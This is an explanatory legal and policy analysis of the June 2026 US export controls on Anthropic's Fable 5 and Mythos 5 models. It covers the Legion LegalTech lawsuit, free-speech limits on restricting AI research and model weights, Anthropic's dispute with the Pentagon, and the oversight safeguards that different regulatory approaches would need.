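Legion LegalTech, the software company whose Canadian developers lost access, brought the main court challenge to the export controls. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

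No ruling had been publicly reported as of early December. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably made most of the case moot, because courts rarely rule on an order that no longer applies. Legion could argue that the government might impose similar controls again and that an 18-day restriction will always end before a court can decide. But it would have to show that it was likely to be affected again, which is harder for a customer like Legion than for Anthropic.

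The 2018 Act also makes such cases hard to win. It exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting unreasonably or without explanation. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but judges set a high bar for the first kind of claim. So Legion had reason to focus on the limits of the statute instead of simply arguing that the order was unfair.

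### Free speech and advance permission

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech before it happens, which lawyers call prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint. Extreme danger may change the result, as it did in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

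Published research on AI has the strongest protection. A paper explaining how to train a model to find vulnerabilities is ordinary scientific speech, even if an attacker could learn from it. A rule requiring official permission to publish it would be a classic prior restraint. Export regulations generally exempt published information, and the department may not use section 4817 to control material covered by an older exemption for publications and similar works.

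Published weights are a harder case because people rarely read them as they would an article, and mainly use them to run a model. The closest precedents involve encryption software in the 1990s, when the government required licences to publish some source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program, partly because the rules gave officials so much discretion. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. In 2000 a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do.

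Weights may get less protection than source code, which programmers read to learn from each other. Researchers can still argue that they study weights to understand how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. That argument would be weaker for a company that published weights mainly to attract customers.

Access to a commercial service probably has the weakest claim to free-speech protection. The June controls did not stop Anthropic from publishing its ideas, and the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States have no constitutional rights. But Anthropic, its American customers and foreigners living in the country have free-speech rights, and the shutdown blocked lawful information as well as any dangerous answers.

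A narrow rule would restrict much less speech, but it also raises a constitutional problem because officials would have to decide which answers are too dangerous based on their content, and courts distrust such judgments. A limit on giving unverified customers working attack code would be easier to defend than a limit on explaining how a vulnerability works.

A 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship set minimum safeguards for licensing systems that restrict speech. Officials may hold up a film only briefly, the government must go to court and prove its case, and the court must decide promptly. If judges applied this standard to published weights, approval regulation would be vulnerable to legal challenge, because the developer must prove that a model is safe and officials can withhold permission while they are undecided.

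### The conflict between Anthropic and the government

The government and Anthropic were already in court against each other when Lutnick sent his letter. Amodei had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which stopped Pentagon suppliers from using Claude. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had sued, accusing the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety.

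Courts have responded differently to that dispute. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that a federal judge in California appeared to doubt that the designation was based on a credible threat rather than retaliation. But a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

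Neither case shows why Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some evidence suggests hostility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But officials had a specific jailbreak report, and they withdrew the controls within three weeks, which would be unusual if they were acting out of hostility.

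Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. The department has not published that evaluation.

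Kessler also explained why no other agency had to approve the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before informing a company that it needs one. This explanation is sound for section 744.22(b), which requires no such consultation, but weak for section 4817, under which several departments are supposed to identify the technology first.

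### Pressure inside a voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to submit their models for review. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS has other ways to restrict a model if its developer bypasses the order's process, and that developers now know this. Developers who are free to refuse a request therefore still have to consider how officials might respond. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described OpenAI as acting under pressure when it limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

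The scheme can also reward companies for joining. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on trusted partners' early access, so developers and officials could keep a powerful model within a small group indefinitely. The article adds that the largest companies may prefer this arrangement to a law, as long as they trust their access to the White House. The law firm A&O Shearman has already advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

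The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before letting a company release it. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so a competitor or voter would have had trouble finding out.

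### The case for speed and secrecy

The government sometimes has good reasons to act quickly. A public comment period usually lasts weeks, during which attackers could use a jailbreak or copy what the model produces. Private letters avoid that delay, and BIS has used them for years to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters also let officials deal with one company's problem without writing a rule for the whole industry. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

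Some secrecy is also necessary. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could teach attackers how to use it, and publishing intelligence about a foreign spy agency's plans could expose the source. A company might reasonably receive information that the public does not.

But these arguments do not justify all the secrecy in June. Anthropic complained that officials had not given it the details of their concern, even though the company had to fix the problem. Keeping the legal basis secret also did little for security. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it, and it contained no technical information that could have helped an attacker.

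The need for speed can justify letting officials act before a hearing, but it doesn't justify skipping the hearing. A law could have allowed an emergency order on 12 June, then required officials to show Anthropic their evidence within a day and a judge to hold a private hearing within a week. Under that law, Anthropic would still have had to restrict Fable 5 that evening, but it could have answered the evidence at a hearing by 19 June instead of relying entirely on negotiation.

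### Which protections each approach needs

Narrow rules and broad powers need different protections, because they leave officials with different amounts of discretion. The last two columns of the table set out what would suit each approach:

| Protection | Controls of June 2026 | Narrow rule | Broad power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | The tested ability and the exact threshold | A general standard and the factors officials must weigh |
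| Written reasons | A type of risk, with no evidence | The test result and its margin of error | A full explanation, with a secret part if necessary |
| Expiry date | None | Automatic, after a few months | After a few weeks, with renewal only on new evidence |
| Court review | Only through narrow legal claims | Whether officials applied the test correctly | Whether the evidence justifies the order, within days |
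| Reports to Congress | Required under section 4817 | Regular figures on models covered and delays | Prompt notice of each order, plus regular reports |

Published criteria matter most for a narrow rule. If developers cannot see the threshold, they cannot tell whether officials are applying it fairly, and officials have much of the freedom they would have under a broad power. Written reasons for decisions under a narrow rule can be short, because each decision rests mostly on a test score.

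Officials who use a broad power need to explain their decisions much more fully, since no published standard can anticipate every danger. The House members' letter to Lutnick suggests what those explanations should cover. The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them to the same standard, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to end the restriction. An official who had to answer the first two questions in writing would find it harder to single out a company for political reasons.

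An expiry date requires officials to justify continuing a restriction. Lutnick's original letter had no expiry date and applied "until further notice". When he eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The controls lasted only 18 days because he chose to withdraw them.

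Court review has to come early to be useful. Under the Frontier Act, an 18-day restriction like the one in June could end before any judge examined the evidence, because a developer could not contest it in court until the order became final. A slower appeal is acceptable under a narrow rule if the restriction is short and the developer can end it by meeting a published condition.

Section 4817 already requires the Commerce Secretary to report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on actions taken under it. Lutnick relied on the section on 12 June, so a report covering the letter is due by 9 December 2026. Such a report comes too late to help a company get its model back, but regular reports would let Congress notice if officials kept sending letters only to companies that had quarrelled with the government.
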